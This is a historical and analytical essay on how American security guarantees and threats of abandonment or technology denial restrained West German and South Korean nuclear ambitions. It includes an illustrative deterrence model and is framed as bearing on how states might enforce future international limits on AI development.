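# Security guarantees as leverage against allied nuclear weapons programmes, and whether they could hold allies to AI limits

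## How a promise of protection gives a patron a hold over its ally

A security guarantee is a promise by a stronger state, the patron, to defend a weaker one, the ally. The United States has given such promises to countries in Europe and East Asia since the early Cold War, and its nuclear arsenal backs most of them. An ally that feels safe under a guarantee has less reason to build nuclear weapons, and it risks losing that protection if it tries. American governments used both the protection and the risk of losing it to keep West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan from getting the bomb. Scholars still dispute how much the guarantee itself contributed, compared with loans, fuel and reactor technology. The dispute also matters for artificial intelligence. If governments ever agree to limit its development, for example by capping the computation used to train a single system, they will need a way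 to hold America's allies to the limit, and alliance ties are one possible way.

*Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018), a study of alliances and the spread of nuclear weapons, begins with an exchange in Seoul in mid-1977. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, met South Korean officials and scientists, partly to discuss what might keep the country away from nuclear weapons. A Korean nuclear scientist proposed that the United States extend to South Korea the same "nuclear umbrella policy" it gave Japan. Sneider thought this made no sense, because South Korea already had a defence treaty with the United States and hosted American tactical nuclear weapons. The only change was that the new president, Jimmy Carter, intended to withdraw American ground troops. Sneider cabled Washington to complain of "ignorance at very senior government levels" about the costs and risks of a weapons programme.

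Two Koreans explained that their countrymen had always regarded the American nuclear weapons in Korea as their nuclear protection, so nobody had needed to talk about an umbrella. If those weapons might now leave with the troops, they wanted Washington to say publicly about South Korea what it said about Japan. The treaty had not changed since the year before, but it had become worth less to the people it covered. A guarantee is awkward to use as leverage because its value to the ally depends on what the ally believes, which the patron only partly controls.

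### What the ally is relying on

Under a nuclear umbrella, or extended deterrence, a patron tries to prevent an attack on its ally by threatening the attacker with unacceptable harm, using nuclear weapons if necessary. This threat is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on the patron's own cities, especially when the attacker can destroy those cities in return. No world government enforces the promise, and the treaties are often vague about what the patron must do.

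Some scholars think allies have less reason to doubt a public treaty, because a patron that breaks one will struggle to find partners afterwards, and a democracy that has pushed a treaty through its legislature probably intends to keep it. Lanoszka doubts that this satisfies governments whose survival is at stake. He argues that allies look past the text to the patron's declared strategy and, above all, to the conventional forces it has stationed locally. Those troops would be in the war from its first day, which makes it hard for the patron to stay out. This idea is older than nuclear weapons. Before the First World War, the French general Ferdinand Foch was asked how many British soldiers France needed, and he replied that one private would do and that the French would take good care to get him killed. Troops can also slow or stop an invasion without the use of nuclear weapons.

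In any such arrangement, the ally fears abandonment, where the patron fails to defend it or withdraws the promise, and the patron fears entrapment, where the ally drags it into a war it does not want. Glenn Snyder described the tension between these fears in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984; online 2011). Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper write that the patron faces a dilemma, because strong commitments make entrapment more likely and weak ones increase the ally's fear of abandonment. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) point out that an ally the patron restrains may come to doubt the relationship and leave it. Stationed troops ease the dilemma somewhat, since joint planning lets the patron see what its ally is preparing and object in time.

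### Why a small plant causes a large alarm

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and the same kind of machine can raise it to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors use or to the around 90 per cent used in a typical weapon.

Plutonium forms inside a reactor while the fuel is in use. It stays in the spent fuel, mixed with highly radioactive waste, until someone dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. A country with working reactors already accumulates spent fuel, so a reprocessing plant may be the main thing it lacks to produce a stock of weapons material. A bomb takes only a few kilograms of plutonium, and a plant far too small to matter to a country's electricity supply can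 separate that much.

Calling a reprocessing plant a "pilot" does little to reassure a patron. In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from France. In a memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the US National Security Council staff linked the purchase to growing concern about South Korea's nuclear weapons intentions. The National Security Archive (2017), a research institute that publishes declassified records, describes the purchase as a plan to acquire the capability to produce plutonium. South Korean leaders denied any military aim. A patron can rarely disprove such a denial, because reprocessing also has a civilian use, recovering plutonium for reactor fuel.

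A government may also engage in nuclear hedging, which means acquiring the ability to build a bomb quickly without deciding to build one. Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2023) cites Japan and West Germany as American allies that invested in capabilities that gave them the option, and at times left their long-term intentions ambiguous.

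International rules remove only part of this grey area. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (the NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are accounting and inspection, mostly by the International Atomic Energy Agency, to detect any diversion of nuclear material. South Korea signed in 1968 and West Germany in 1969, but neither ratified the treaty until 1975. The treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, so a safeguarded plant is legal even though it leaves its owner much closer to a weapon than a country with no plant at all. A patron that strongly opposes its ally getting the bomb will therefore often want the ally to have no such plant, which is more than the treaty requires.

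### Three ways to apply the guarantee, or something else

A patron's chance of success depends a good deal on whether it acts before or after its ally starts a weapons programme. *Grand Strategy* (2025), an explainer from the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, distinguishes deterrence, which seeks to prevent an unwanted action and so keep the status quo, from compellence, which threatens another state to make it act and so change the status quo. Discouraging an ally from starting a programme is deterrence, while making it shut one down is compellence, which scholars mostly agree is harder. Lanoszka, who finds that alliances are generally better at preventing programmes than ending them, gives two reasons. A government that has started a programme has usually already weighed the risks and accepted them. And if it started because it had stopped trusting the guarantee, the patron has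 to repair the guarantee while also applying pressure.

A patron has three levers for either job, and accounts of the Cold War often fail to distinguish them. Reassurance makes the guarantee more believable, through stationed troops, arms supplies or shared planning, so the ally feels less need for a bomb. Alliance coercion is the threat to reduce or end protection unless the ally gives up a nuclear activity. Technology denial is the threat to withhold loans, fuel, equipment or know-how that the ally cannot easily get elsewhere, without changing the protection. Lodal and Elliott described a clear case of technology denial, in which the embassy in Seoul would point out that reprocessing could jeopardise American help with civilian nuclear power, in particular a pending loan from the Export-Import Bank, the US government's export lender. The loan was for South Korea's second American-built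 power reactor.

An American diplomat could use all three levers in one conversation, and some did. They should still be kept separate, because what an ally's concession shows depends on what caused it. If South Korea gave way because it wanted a reactor loan, the episode is evidence about export credit and only weak evidence about alliances.

Technology denial has limits. Lanoszka notes that governments often put up with economic punishment out of national pride and are good at finding ways round it. He still rates such punishment as the best tool a patron has, particularly when it falls on the nuclear programme itself. It is stronger when the patron dominates the market, as the United States did for reactors and enriched uranium in the 1970s. A supplier with many competitors could not have asked for nearly as much.

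Alliance coercion runs into a problem when an ally wants a bomb because it fears that its patron will leave, and the patron responds by threatening to leave. Lanoszka asks how fears of abandonment can prompt an interest in nuclear weapons while threats of abandonment can end it. A threat to leave frightens only an ally that believes in the patron's guarantee, and making the threat gives the ally a new reason to stop believing in that guarantee.

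Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, uses the case of West Germany between 1954 and 1969 to argue that a guarantee alone may fail to stop an ally from seeking a bomb, and that the patron may also have to threaten abandonment. In a review of the article, *Article Review 50*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2016) explains Gerzhoy's view that allies in dangerous places can never be fully confident of their patron, now or later, and so will be interested in a bomb however strong the guarantee looks. On this account, the threat works when the ally depends heavily on the patron for its defence and the patron assures it that protection will continue or grow if it complies. Miller finds the case persuasive but notes that it leaves the assurance vague, including how many troops and what sort of consultation would be enough.

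### A worked example

A small model helps show when Lanoszka's paradox is fatal and when Gerzhoy's remedy could work. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let V be the value to the ally of full protection, and let q be the ally's belief, between 0 and 1, that the patron would defend it. Without a bomb, the ally has protection worth qV. A bomb of its own would supply a share b of full protection, and the programme costs c. As long as the patron stays, the bomb helps only where the patron would have failed to come, so it adds b(1 − q)V. If the patron leaves, the ally has only the bomb, and it loses q(1 − b)V, the part of the patron's expected protection that the bomb cannot replace. Finally, t is the chance that the patron leaves in response to the programme, and e is any economic penalty. The ally builds if

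b(1 − q)V − c > t·q(1 − b)V + e

The left side is the net gain from building, and the right side is the expected punishment. This example uses V = 100, b = 0.5 and c = 10, and starts with e = 0.

| Ally's belief (q) | Net gain from building | Loss if the patron is certain to leave | What stops the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −5 | 45 | No threat needed |
| 0.6 | 10 | 30 | A chance of leaving (t) above one third |
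| 0.3 | 25 | 15 | Certain departure plus an economic penalty of at least 10 |

At q = 0.9, the bomb isn't worth its cost to the ally, so the promise of protection is enough to stop it from building. At q = 0.6, the ally would build if left alone, but it would lose 30 if the patron withdrew, so a threat to withdraw stops it if the chance of the patron following through is better than one in three. At q = 0.3, the ally wants a bomb most but the threat is too weak to stop it, because it gains 25 by building and loses only 15 even if the patron is certain to withdraw.

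With these numbers, a threat to leave can decide the matter by itself only when q is between 0.4 and 0.8. Above that range the patron does not need the threat, and below it the threat is too small. The economic penalty, e, does not depend on q in the formula, because an ally that has lost all faith in its patron's military protection may still want its loans.

The model also shows how a threat to leave can fail by making the ally trust the patron slightly less. Suppose the patron convinces the ally at q = 0.6 that there is an even chance it will leave if the ally keeps building. The ally's expected loss is 15 and its gain is 10, so it stops. But if hearing the threat lowers the ally's belief to 0.5, the gain from building rises to 15 and the expected loss falls to 12.5, so the ally carries on.

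Gerzhoy pairs the threat with an assurance, which changes the same calculation by making compliance more valuable. If the ally at q = 0.6 thinks that giving up the programme would raise its chance of protection to 0.7, compliance is worth another 10, which cancels the whole gain from building even without a threat. But the ally has to believe the assurance from a government that is also threatening to withdraw its protection.

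Raising t is no easier. Ending an American alliance involves Congress and several government agencies, as Lanoszka observes, and it would alarm other allies and might tempt the adversary to attack. An ally can work this out and discount the threat to leave. Evidence that the patron wants to leave anyway, such as a president having already announced a troop withdrawal, would make the threat believable, but it would also lower q. Debs and Monteiro argue in *Nuclear Politics* that different security environments call for different tools, and the table fits that view, since no single tool is best at every level of belief.

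In real cases, q cannot be measured directly. Narang, writing on the nuclear umbrella, warns that analysts cannot directly observe what protected states believe, so historians have to infer it from what leaders said and did, sometimes while those leaders were bargaining for more troops. The model also leaves out domestic politics and national prestige, either of which might lead a state to start or end a programme whatever the patron does.

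Miller offers several possible reasons why an ally would start a nuclear programme when it could work out in advance that its patron would crush it. The ally may gamble on secrecy, or it may want a bargaining chip to trade for more protection. It may also not expect the pressure, since Miller's own research suggests that the United States had no credible reputation for enforcing non-proliferation before the 1970s. Lanoszka is sceptical of the bargaining-chip explanation. A nuclear bluff visible enough for the patron to notice may also provoke the adversary, and an ally that is unsure how its patron will behave will struggle to run a scheme that depends on predicting it. Allies that foresaw the pressure and never began a programme have left little trace in the archives, so the historical record probably over-represents governments that were unusually frightened or that misjudged their patron.

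The ally's loss also depends on when the patron discovers the programme. The value b = 0.5 applies to a finished weapon, and until the bomb exists b is close to zero. If the patron leaves before then, the ally loses the whole of qV. At q = 0.3 that is 30, twice what it would lose with a working bomb, and the adversary has a strong reason to act before the work is done. A programme is therefore easiest to stop while it is unfinished, and it gets harder to stop with each year that the patron fails to notice it. Lanoszka makes a similar point about South Korea, whose programme was relatively easy to cancel because it was still at an early stage when the Americans found it.

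## West Germany, 1954 to 1975: troops, shared weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

West Germany had very little in the way of a nuclear weapons programme for the United States to stop. Its one known attempt at a bomb was a short-lived project with France and Italy, which a French president ended. For most of the next two decades, American officials worried about whether West Germany, a rich ally on the front line of the Cold War, would keep the option of a bomb open or give it up for good. Scholars disagree about how much American threats influenced its decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

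### A pledge with gaps in it

In 1954 the Western powers were preparing to end their occupation of West Germany, let it rearm and admit it to NATO. According to *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024), they first required Chancellor Konrad Adenauer to renounce the development of nuclear weapons within the country. He did so, and West Germany regained its sovereignty. The allies did not have to threaten to withdraw protection, because they were still settling the terms on which they would grant it.

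The promise covered only production on West German territory, as Lanoszka points out, so a German share in a bomb built in France would not break it. In November 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Adenauer whether he still stood by the promise. Adenauer said that he did, but that it bound him only as long as circumstances remained unchanged, and that the former secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had agreed with this reading. State Department officials looked into the claim in 1962 but could not confirm that Dulles had agreed, and they thought the legal principle was doubtful.

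Kennedy was unsure what to conclude from this. The day after the meeting, he wrote to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that Adenauer clearly thought a national German bomb undesirable. But his adviser Charles Bohlen later recalled that Kennedy had private reservations about what Germany might do if circumstances changed.

### Troop cuts in the newspaper

President Dwight Eisenhower's defence policy, the New Look, relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation and promised to save money on conventional forces. West Germans had reason to dislike it, because the United States might not start a nuclear war over a limited Soviet attack, and if it did, much of the destruction would fall on Germany. In 1955 NATO's Carte Blanche exercise simulated a nuclear war over the alliance's own territory, with more than five million simulated West German casualties. The published results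 caused an uproar.

Adenauer tolerated the doctrine as long as the troops stayed. On 13 July 1956, the *New York Times* reported that Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Nobody had threatened West Germany, and Lanoszka calls the report unsubstantiated. But Adenauer wrote to Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in American reliability, and his diplomats asked for reassurance about the troops. In a letter that autumn, he predicted that American soldiers would leave Germany, and even all of Europe, within four years at most.

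He was wrong about the date, but American governments in the first decade of the Cold War did hope to build up France and West Germany until the two could face the Soviet Union without American troops. *Stuck Onshore*, a study of why that plan failed, attributes much of the failure to geography. It argues that West German rearmament would have tempted the Soviet Union to attack before it was complete, so the European allies had good reason to obstruct the plan. Eisenhower concluded in the autumn of 1956 that he could not take divisions out of Europe, partly because of the effect on Adenauer.

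By then Adenauer was making other arrangements. In October he promoted his minister of atomic affairs, Franz Josef Strauss, to minister of defence. In February 1957 he told a press conference that France and Germany might produce nuclear weapons together on French soil, which the wording of the 1954 pledge allowed. In January 1958 the Bundestag, the West German parliament, permitted the armed forces to acquire vehicles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Meanwhile France, West Germany and Italy had begun a joint weapons project.

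Lanoszka argues that fears about troops prompted this partnership, but he dates it to 1956 in some passages and the start of the work to December 1957 in another. The difference matters because, on the later date, the project began seventeen months after the newspaper report, and many other things could have influenced Adenauer in between. The link is still plausible, since Strauss's promotion and the remarks to the press came during those months.

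American officials knew that the three governments were working together, but not how far the work involved nuclear weapons. They also had no settled view of what they wanted. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, a survey of declassified records, says that Eisenhower did not object to a West German bomb, on the principle of "one main enemy at a time", but that most of his officials were far less comfortable with the idea. In June 1958 Charles de Gaulle, who wanted a purely French bomb, returned to power and cancelled the project.

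Bonn did not try again. Lanoszka thinks that other European partners were unlikely to come forward and that a domestic programme would have risked detection and censure. As far as the record shows, a scare about American troops helped to start the only joint project, and it ended because a partner changed its mind. Washington did not use reassurance, alliance coercion or technology denial to stop it.

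Some historians doubt that West Germany ever had much ambition to build nuclear weapons. Badalassi and Gloriant, in *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence*, argue that scholars, mainly American ones, adopted the Kennedy and Johnson administrations' alarm about such an ambition. Andreas Lutsch, a contributor to their volume, concludes that Adenauer had no national nuclear ambition, because West German leaders understood how dangerous any weapons project would be without American approval. The Wilson Center's *Strategic Gossip* objects that some studies treat joint projects with allies as evidence of a wish for an independent bomb, and that they combine the intentions of the 1950s with nuclear energy capabilities that West Germany acquired only a decade later.

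The complaint seems fair. The three governments did not intend their project to work against NATO, and a share in weapons produced on French soil would not obviously have given Adenauer any that he could fire alone. But Lutsch's explanation weakens the coercion argument less than it seems to. If German leaders held back because they foresaw how Washington would react, American power restrained them without the need for a threat.

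### A share in American weapons

The United States gave West Germany a share in American nuclear weapons as a substitute for a German bomb. Under NATO arrangements developed from the late 1950s, American soldiers kept custody of the warheads while West German units operated aircraft and missiles that could carry them, so neither side could use the weapons without the other. Miller counts this physical access, a formal treaty and hundreds of thousands of American troops as parts of perhaps the strongest commitment the United States has ever made to an ally. Badalassi and Gloriant note, however, that European allies hosting such weapons had only a marginal role in commanding them.

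Dual control helps an ally only if its patron decides to fight. Bonn feared that the United States would stay out of a war and keep the warheads in American hands. Kennedy's strategy of flexible response added to this fear, because it called for meeting a limited attack with conventional forces before turning to nuclear weapons. Strauss thought this would encourage the Soviet Union to try a limited attack on West Germany. In 1965 Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and then under President Lyndon Johnson, admitted to his West German counterpart that there was no rational plan for using the nuclear weapons based in Europe.

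West Germany cared about its rank among the allies as well as its safety. Britain had its own nuclear weapons and France was acquiring them. State Department officials concluded in 1962 that Adenauer would not accept a lower rank than either. They also concluded that he expected domestic pressure for a national deterrent to grow unless the allies found a satisfactory joint arrangement.

The Multilateral Force, or MLF, was an American proposal for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles. The participating countries would own and pay for it jointly, and sailors from several of them would crew each ship, so no single government could take the missiles for itself. It was much harder to settle who would fire them. The United States expected to keep a veto. The N.Z. Press Association's *Nuclear Arms in Europe* reported that in February 1963 Kennedy spoke of the difficulty of polling fifteen nations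 in a crisis, and doubted that the allies could for now get more than "a greater voice" in advance planning.

Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that one reason for the fleet was to make it harder for the Germans to press for nuclear weapons of their own. He warned Macmillan that if it failed, the Germans would move in more dangerous directions, perhaps a secret deal with the French at first and an independent effort later. He also suspected that they might lose interest once they realised how little they were getting for their money. The Soviet diplomat Georgi Kornienko thought, on the contrary, that contact with the weapons would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease" and take it a step closer to a bomb.

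Bonn supported the plan for the fleet to the end because, according to Lanoszka, West German leaders saw it as a way to tie American nuclear power to Europe's defence. They also found the American fear of a German bomb useful. West German ministers said that the fleet would strengthen moderate leaders and help to prevent nationalistic adventures, which implied that its failure might do the opposite. An ally can use its patron's suspicion that it wants a bomb as leverage, even when it has no weapons programme to give up.

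Almost nobody else wanted the fleet. The British wanted to protect their own deterrent, and their voters cared about its independence. De Gaulle saw the plan as an American challenge to his leadership in Europe. The Soviet Union came to reject any non-proliferation treaty that permitted the fleet, so Washington had to choose between the two. The Johnson administration quietly dropped the fleet as a solution for West Germany between late 1964 and early 1965.

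In 1966 McNamara recommended giving priority instead to a Nuclear Planning Group, where ministers from allies without nuclear weapons would get information about them and discuss how NATO might use them. The group had no power to decide. Lanoszka counts the outcome as a defeat for Bonn, which had wanted a share in the weapons themselves and was only given a part in these discussions. Miller, reviewing Gerzhoy's account, observes that the loss of the fleet seems to have undermined American assurances and led Bonn to consider nuclear weapons again. If so, troops and consultation alone had not been enough to reassure it. Kennedy had predicted that the fleet's failure would push the Germans towards a bomb of their own, but no national weapons programme followed.

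### A threat made to the British

In September 1962, Kennedy made the plainest American threat to withdraw forces over nuclear weapons, but he made it to the British defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, not to the Germans. According to Thorneycroft's record of his conversations with McNamara and Kennedy in Washington, which the Wilson Center published, Kennedy said that if Germany began a nuclear weapons programme, the United States would have to reconsider its guarantee to station forces in Europe and "might even have to 'haul out'".

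This is good evidence that Kennedy was willing to consider abandonment, but it does not show that Bonn heard him, and a threat can only coerce a government that knows about it. West Germany also had no weapons programme to stop. In July 1962 the American embassy in Bonn found no deliberate intention to start one, either alone or with the French, although some leaders kept the possibility in mind. In June 1963 American intelligence analysts found no sign of plans for an independent weapons capability, but they thought that large power reactors and a plant for processing spent fuel would bring the country to the threshold of one.

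In a February 1963 memorandum to two senior officials, *President Kennedy to Honorable William Tyler and Honorable Paul Nitze* (1963), Kennedy again doubted whether West Germany would keep to the 1954 pledge. That month the new West German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, assured him that his country would not go on nuclear "adventures", alone or with France. In May the president's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the Central Intelligence Agency and the Atomic Energy Commission to look for Franco-German nuclear cooperation anyway. State Department intelligence staff found no evidence of a secret weapons programme.

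West Germany made its first formal concession later in 1963, when it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests above ground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed on the ban, and the United States then opened the treaty to every state, partly in the hope of obstructing West German and Chinese programmes. Bonn had no tests to give up, but it objected because East Germany could sign too and might then gain the diplomatic recognition that West Germany had worked for years to deny it. Lanoszka accepts that the United States extracted West Germany's signature, which he attributes to alliance considerations, but he describes no specific threat.

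In January 1963 Adenauer signed the Élysée Treaty, a friendship treaty with France. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that Washington responded by pressing for his replacement by the more pro-American Ludwig Erhard, who became chancellor that October. Lanoszka counters that Adenauer's party had agreed after the 1961 election that he would step down, because its coalition partner insisted on it. Since that agreement predated the treaty, American displeasure can at most have influenced when he left or who succeeded him.

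### Paying for the troops

American officials did threaten West Germany with troop withdrawals during the 1960s. They did it over money.

The United States kept six divisions in West Germany. The soldiers were paid in dollars and bought German goods, so dollars built up in Germany and American gold reserves fell. The foreign exchange cost of the troops rose from $345 million in 1956 to $749 million in 1962. Washington wanted Bonn to make "offset" purchases, buying a dollar's worth of American arms for every dollar the United States spent defending Europe from German soil. The West Germans complained that the weapons were out of date. While he was defence minister, Strauss also made more direct influence over the use of nuclear weapons one of his conditions for buying on such a scale.

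In October 1963 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, publicly promised to keep the six divisions in Germany as long as they were needed. A day earlier he had privately told the West German defence minister that the troops would stay only if West Germany kept up its payments. Kennedy repeated the public promise at a press conference on 31 October, saying that he planned no reduction in combat units (Past Daily, *President Kennedy Gives a Press Conference October 31 1963*). McNamara later told his West German counterpart that he was making no threats, but that the United States could not possibly accept the gold drain without German help. The Americans softened their warnings because they were trying to coerce an ally without frightening it or encouraging the Soviet Union.

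Erhard promised full payment but did not deliver it. In the first year of the 1964 agreement, his government paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion due, then cut taxes and expanded welfare programmes. The dispute reached a crisis in 1966, when Britain, struggling to defend the pound, threatened to bring its troops home from Germany. Erhard travelled to Washington to see Johnson, but the visit went disastrously. His government collapsed soon afterwards, one week into three-way negotiations over troops and payments. The three countries settled in 1967. The United States withdrew 35,000 military personnel and Britain 5,000, while West Germany agreed to further offsets and gained more flexibility through purchases of American Treasury bonds.

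The Americans linked troops to payments for several years, got less money than they had asked for, helped to weaken a friendly chancellor and reduced the force anyway. Lanoszka treats this as evidence that the United States had little economic leverage over a country that was becoming an economic powerhouse. That is reasonable, but it does not show that a threat over nuclear weapons would also have failed. The Americans were threatening to reduce their force, not to withdraw it, and Bonn's refusal to spend money was much less provocative than building a bomb would have been. In the exchanges that Lanoszka reports, nobody made the troops conditional on West Germany's nuclear conduct. The episode weakens the general claim that dependence made Bonn obedient, but it does not show what would have happened if Bonn had begun a real programme and Washington had threatened to withdraw all its troops.

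### The treaty

China tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964, and a panel that Johnson set up advised him in January 1965 to make non-proliferation a top priority and to work with the Soviet Union on it. Once the Americans had given up the MLF, the two superpowers could agree on a worldwide treaty. American officials reported, in a document from the National Security Archive, that many West Germans were angry because Washington had recently urged them to join a nuclear fleet and was now urging them to renounce nuclear weapons.

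In April 1967 Johnson travelled to Germany for Adenauer's funeral. A background paper for the trip, which the National Security Archive has published as *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), traces all the German objections to an unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons forever without some prospect that the Soviet Union would soften its opposition to German reunification. On this reading, the treaty asked Bonn to give up a bargaining chip for nothing in return. The paper also records that the Germans expected tremendous international pressure to sign. In March, Hughes (1967), the head of State Department intelligence, had suggested in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* that they would sign in the end.

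In public, West German critics of the treaty used more extreme language, comparing it to Versailles and Yalta. They included Adenauer, Strauss and Kurt Georg Kiesinger, who became chancellor in 1966. West Germany's civilian nuclear industry was among the most advanced in the world, and officials also feared that international inspectors, some of them Soviet, would steal its secrets.

West Germany had bargaining power over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to a West German assessment in the Wilson Center's archive, the Soviet Union wanted only a treaty that West Germany signed, so a German refusal might doom the agreement. The superpowers made concessions, letting inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic energy community, apply the international safeguards and limiting the treaty's initial term to twenty-five years. The United States also accepted that a future federal Europe could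 have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it.

In February 1968, Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, made the warning explicit to Rainer Barzel, who led the Christian Democrats in parliament and was visiting as Kiesinger's envoy. According to the American transcript, Rostow told him that if West Germany refused to sign the treaty and defended itself with its own nuclear weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and enter a very difficult period in which it might well be destroyed.

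Kiesinger did not sign the treaty, which divided his coalition of the two largest parties. Strauss, now finance minister, threatened to resign and bring the government down if West Germany agreed to it. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes how Kiesinger postponed the decision until the 1969 election. An American diplomat reckoned that none of the fifty or sixty most important politicians and officials in Bonn supported the treaty, although many sceptics thought the country should sign it. Even then, the dispute was not about whether West Germany should control or produce nuclear weapons.

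After the election, Willy Brandt of the Social Democrats led a coalition without the Christian Democrats. He wanted better relations with Eastern Europe (a policy called Ostpolitik), and the Soviet bloc regarded the treaty as one test of his sincerity. Benedikt Schoenborn, also writing in Badalassi and Gloriant's book, adds that Brandt believed the Nazi past gave West Germany a particular moral duty to seek peace, which included openly choosing to stay non-nuclear. His government signed on 28 November 1969. The new Nixon administration had mostly stayed out of the matter, and according to an American document of the period, this "absence of pressure" reduced emotional resistance in Germany.

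West Germany took more than five years to ratify the treaty after signing it. Kuentzel (2014), in *Bonn und die Bombe*, reprints the government's declarations on signature and ratification, the second dated 2 May 1975. Lanoszka mentions that some scholars attribute ratification to Christian Democrats' changing views of their country's place in the world. He reports no American threat at this stage.

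### Coercion or domestic politics

Miller is persuaded by Gerzhoy's argument that American threats and assurances together made Bonn back away from a bomb. Miller also credits him with explaining why Bonn was interested in one, which an earlier theory by Monteiro and Debs cannot do. They expect an ally to see little benefit in a bomb when a powerful patron shares its serious threats and can deal with them. The United States shared West Germany's only serious threat, the Soviet Union, and had committed an enormous force against it, yet Bonn was still interested in a bomb.

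Gerzhoy's premise that allies never fully trust a patron explains why a protected ally might always have some interest in nuclear weapons, but a constant doubt can't explain why West Germany's interest rose in 1956. Lanoszka's emphasis on troops explains the rise better, because a report of troop cuts had just reached Adenauer and his letters are about the troops.

Gerzhoy's argument is weakest on the treaty itself. Lanoszka says it depends on the conversation between Rostow and Barzel, after which, in Gerzhoy's view, West German leaders faced unsustainable pressure to sign. Lanoszka objects that Bonn had already decided against an independent bomb, so the condition in Rostow's warning did not apply. That does not fully answer Gerzhoy, because Washington wanted a permanent renunciation, which Kiesinger was withholding. Lanoszka's better point is that Barzel left the threat out of his memorandum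 to Kiesinger on the meeting. Barzel may have passed it on orally, but showing that the threat worked requires some evidence that Kiesinger received it.

The dates also weaken the case that the February 1968 warning changed West German policy. Gerzhoy notes that Kiesinger moved during 1967 from hostile criticism of the treaty to private assurances that he would not obstruct it, and attributes this to heavy American pressure. The warning came too late to have caused that shift. Lanoszka suggests that the earlier hostility was partly a bargaining tactic, and the concessions Bonn obtained make that believable. A different chancellor signed the treaty twenty-one months after the warning, when Washington was applying almost no pressure.

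But domestic politics doesn't fully explain why West Germany signed either, and the best evidence comes from Lanoszka's own chapter. Kiesinger said in 1966 that West Germany could not reject a non-proliferation treaty, and in 1969 that in the end there was nothing one could do against a superpower. Egon Bahr, Brandt's closest adviser, wrote in 1968 that straining relations with "our protector, the United States" was a serious matter and that refusal would isolate the country from its other allies too. Both men sounded as though they felt they had little choice. Lanoszka concedes a good deal to Gerzhoy by calling the coercion "more psychic than actual". Dependence on American protection probably made West Germany likely to sign sooner or later. German party politics decided when it signed and under which government, and Brandt's eastern policy turned signing from a humiliation into something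 his government could use.

Among the other steps, Gerzhoy's combination of pressure and assurance best fits those of the early 1960s, when Kennedy worried aloud about leaving, offered a share in a nuclear fleet and obtained West Germany's signature on the test ban, although evidence linking the threat to the signature is missing. It does not fit the project with France and Italy, which de Gaulle ended, or West Germany's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. Jonas Schneider challenged Gerzhoy's article, and Gerzhoy replied, in their *Correspondence* (2016). *The only choice is both choices* (Korda, 2018) takes a middle position and argues that a patron should not rely on assurance or coercion alone. The West German case only partly supports this argument, because the Americans used both but the documents rarely show either one changing a specific decision.

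Technology denial played little part in West Germany's case. The country was rich, its nuclear industry was strong, and the treaty left it free to enrich and reprocess. In 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that within several years West German power stations could produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year. By 1976 the country had seven power reactors running and twelve under construction, could enrich and reprocess, and had sold sensitive nuclear technology to Brazil, to Washington's dismay.

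## South Korea, 1969 to 1976: a troop withdrawal, a secret programme and a cancelled plant

Unlike West Germany, South Korea had a secret national programme to build nuclear weapons. President Park Chung-hee, a general who had ruled the country since the early 1960s, started it in the early 1970s. American diplomats began to suspect it in July 1974, and eighteen months later Park gave up the French reprocessing plant on which it depended. American officials recorded in detail how they brought this about, but the Korean side is poorly documented. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, a collection of declassified cables with commentary, notes that records of Park's decisions may not exist, and that it is unclear what happened to his papers after his assassination in 1979.

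### Why Park wanted a bomb

*The Failed Plan* (Han, 2023) begins its account in the late 1960s. In January 1968 North Korean commandos sent to kill President Park Chung-hee got within a kilometre of the Blue House, his residence in Seoul. Two days later North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship. Park wanted to retaliate, but the Americans refused and sent Cyrus Vance, a former deputy secretary of defence, who agreed with Park on more military aid instead. Vance later recalled that Washington would have reconsidered its relationship with South Korea if Park had struck back. In April 1969 North Korean fighters shot down an American intelligence plane, killing all 31 people on board, and President Richard Nixon did not retaliate either. In Washington this looked like ordinary caution about being drawn into a war, but Park had reason to wonder what it would take for the Americans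 to fight.

In July 1969 Nixon announced what became known as the Nixon Doctrine. The United States would keep its treaty commitments and shield allies against nuclear powers. For other kinds of attack, it would supply arms and money but expect the threatened country to take the main responsibility for its own defence. North Korea had no nuclear weapons, so the war South Korea was most likely to face fell into the second category. In March 1970 Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country by the end of 1971. Park objected strongly, but the troops left on schedule. The historian Se Young Jang, whose interviews with former officials Burr draws on, calls the decision a major catalyst for Park's interest in a bomb, because it persuaded him that Washington might abandon South Korea for the sake of its wider interests.

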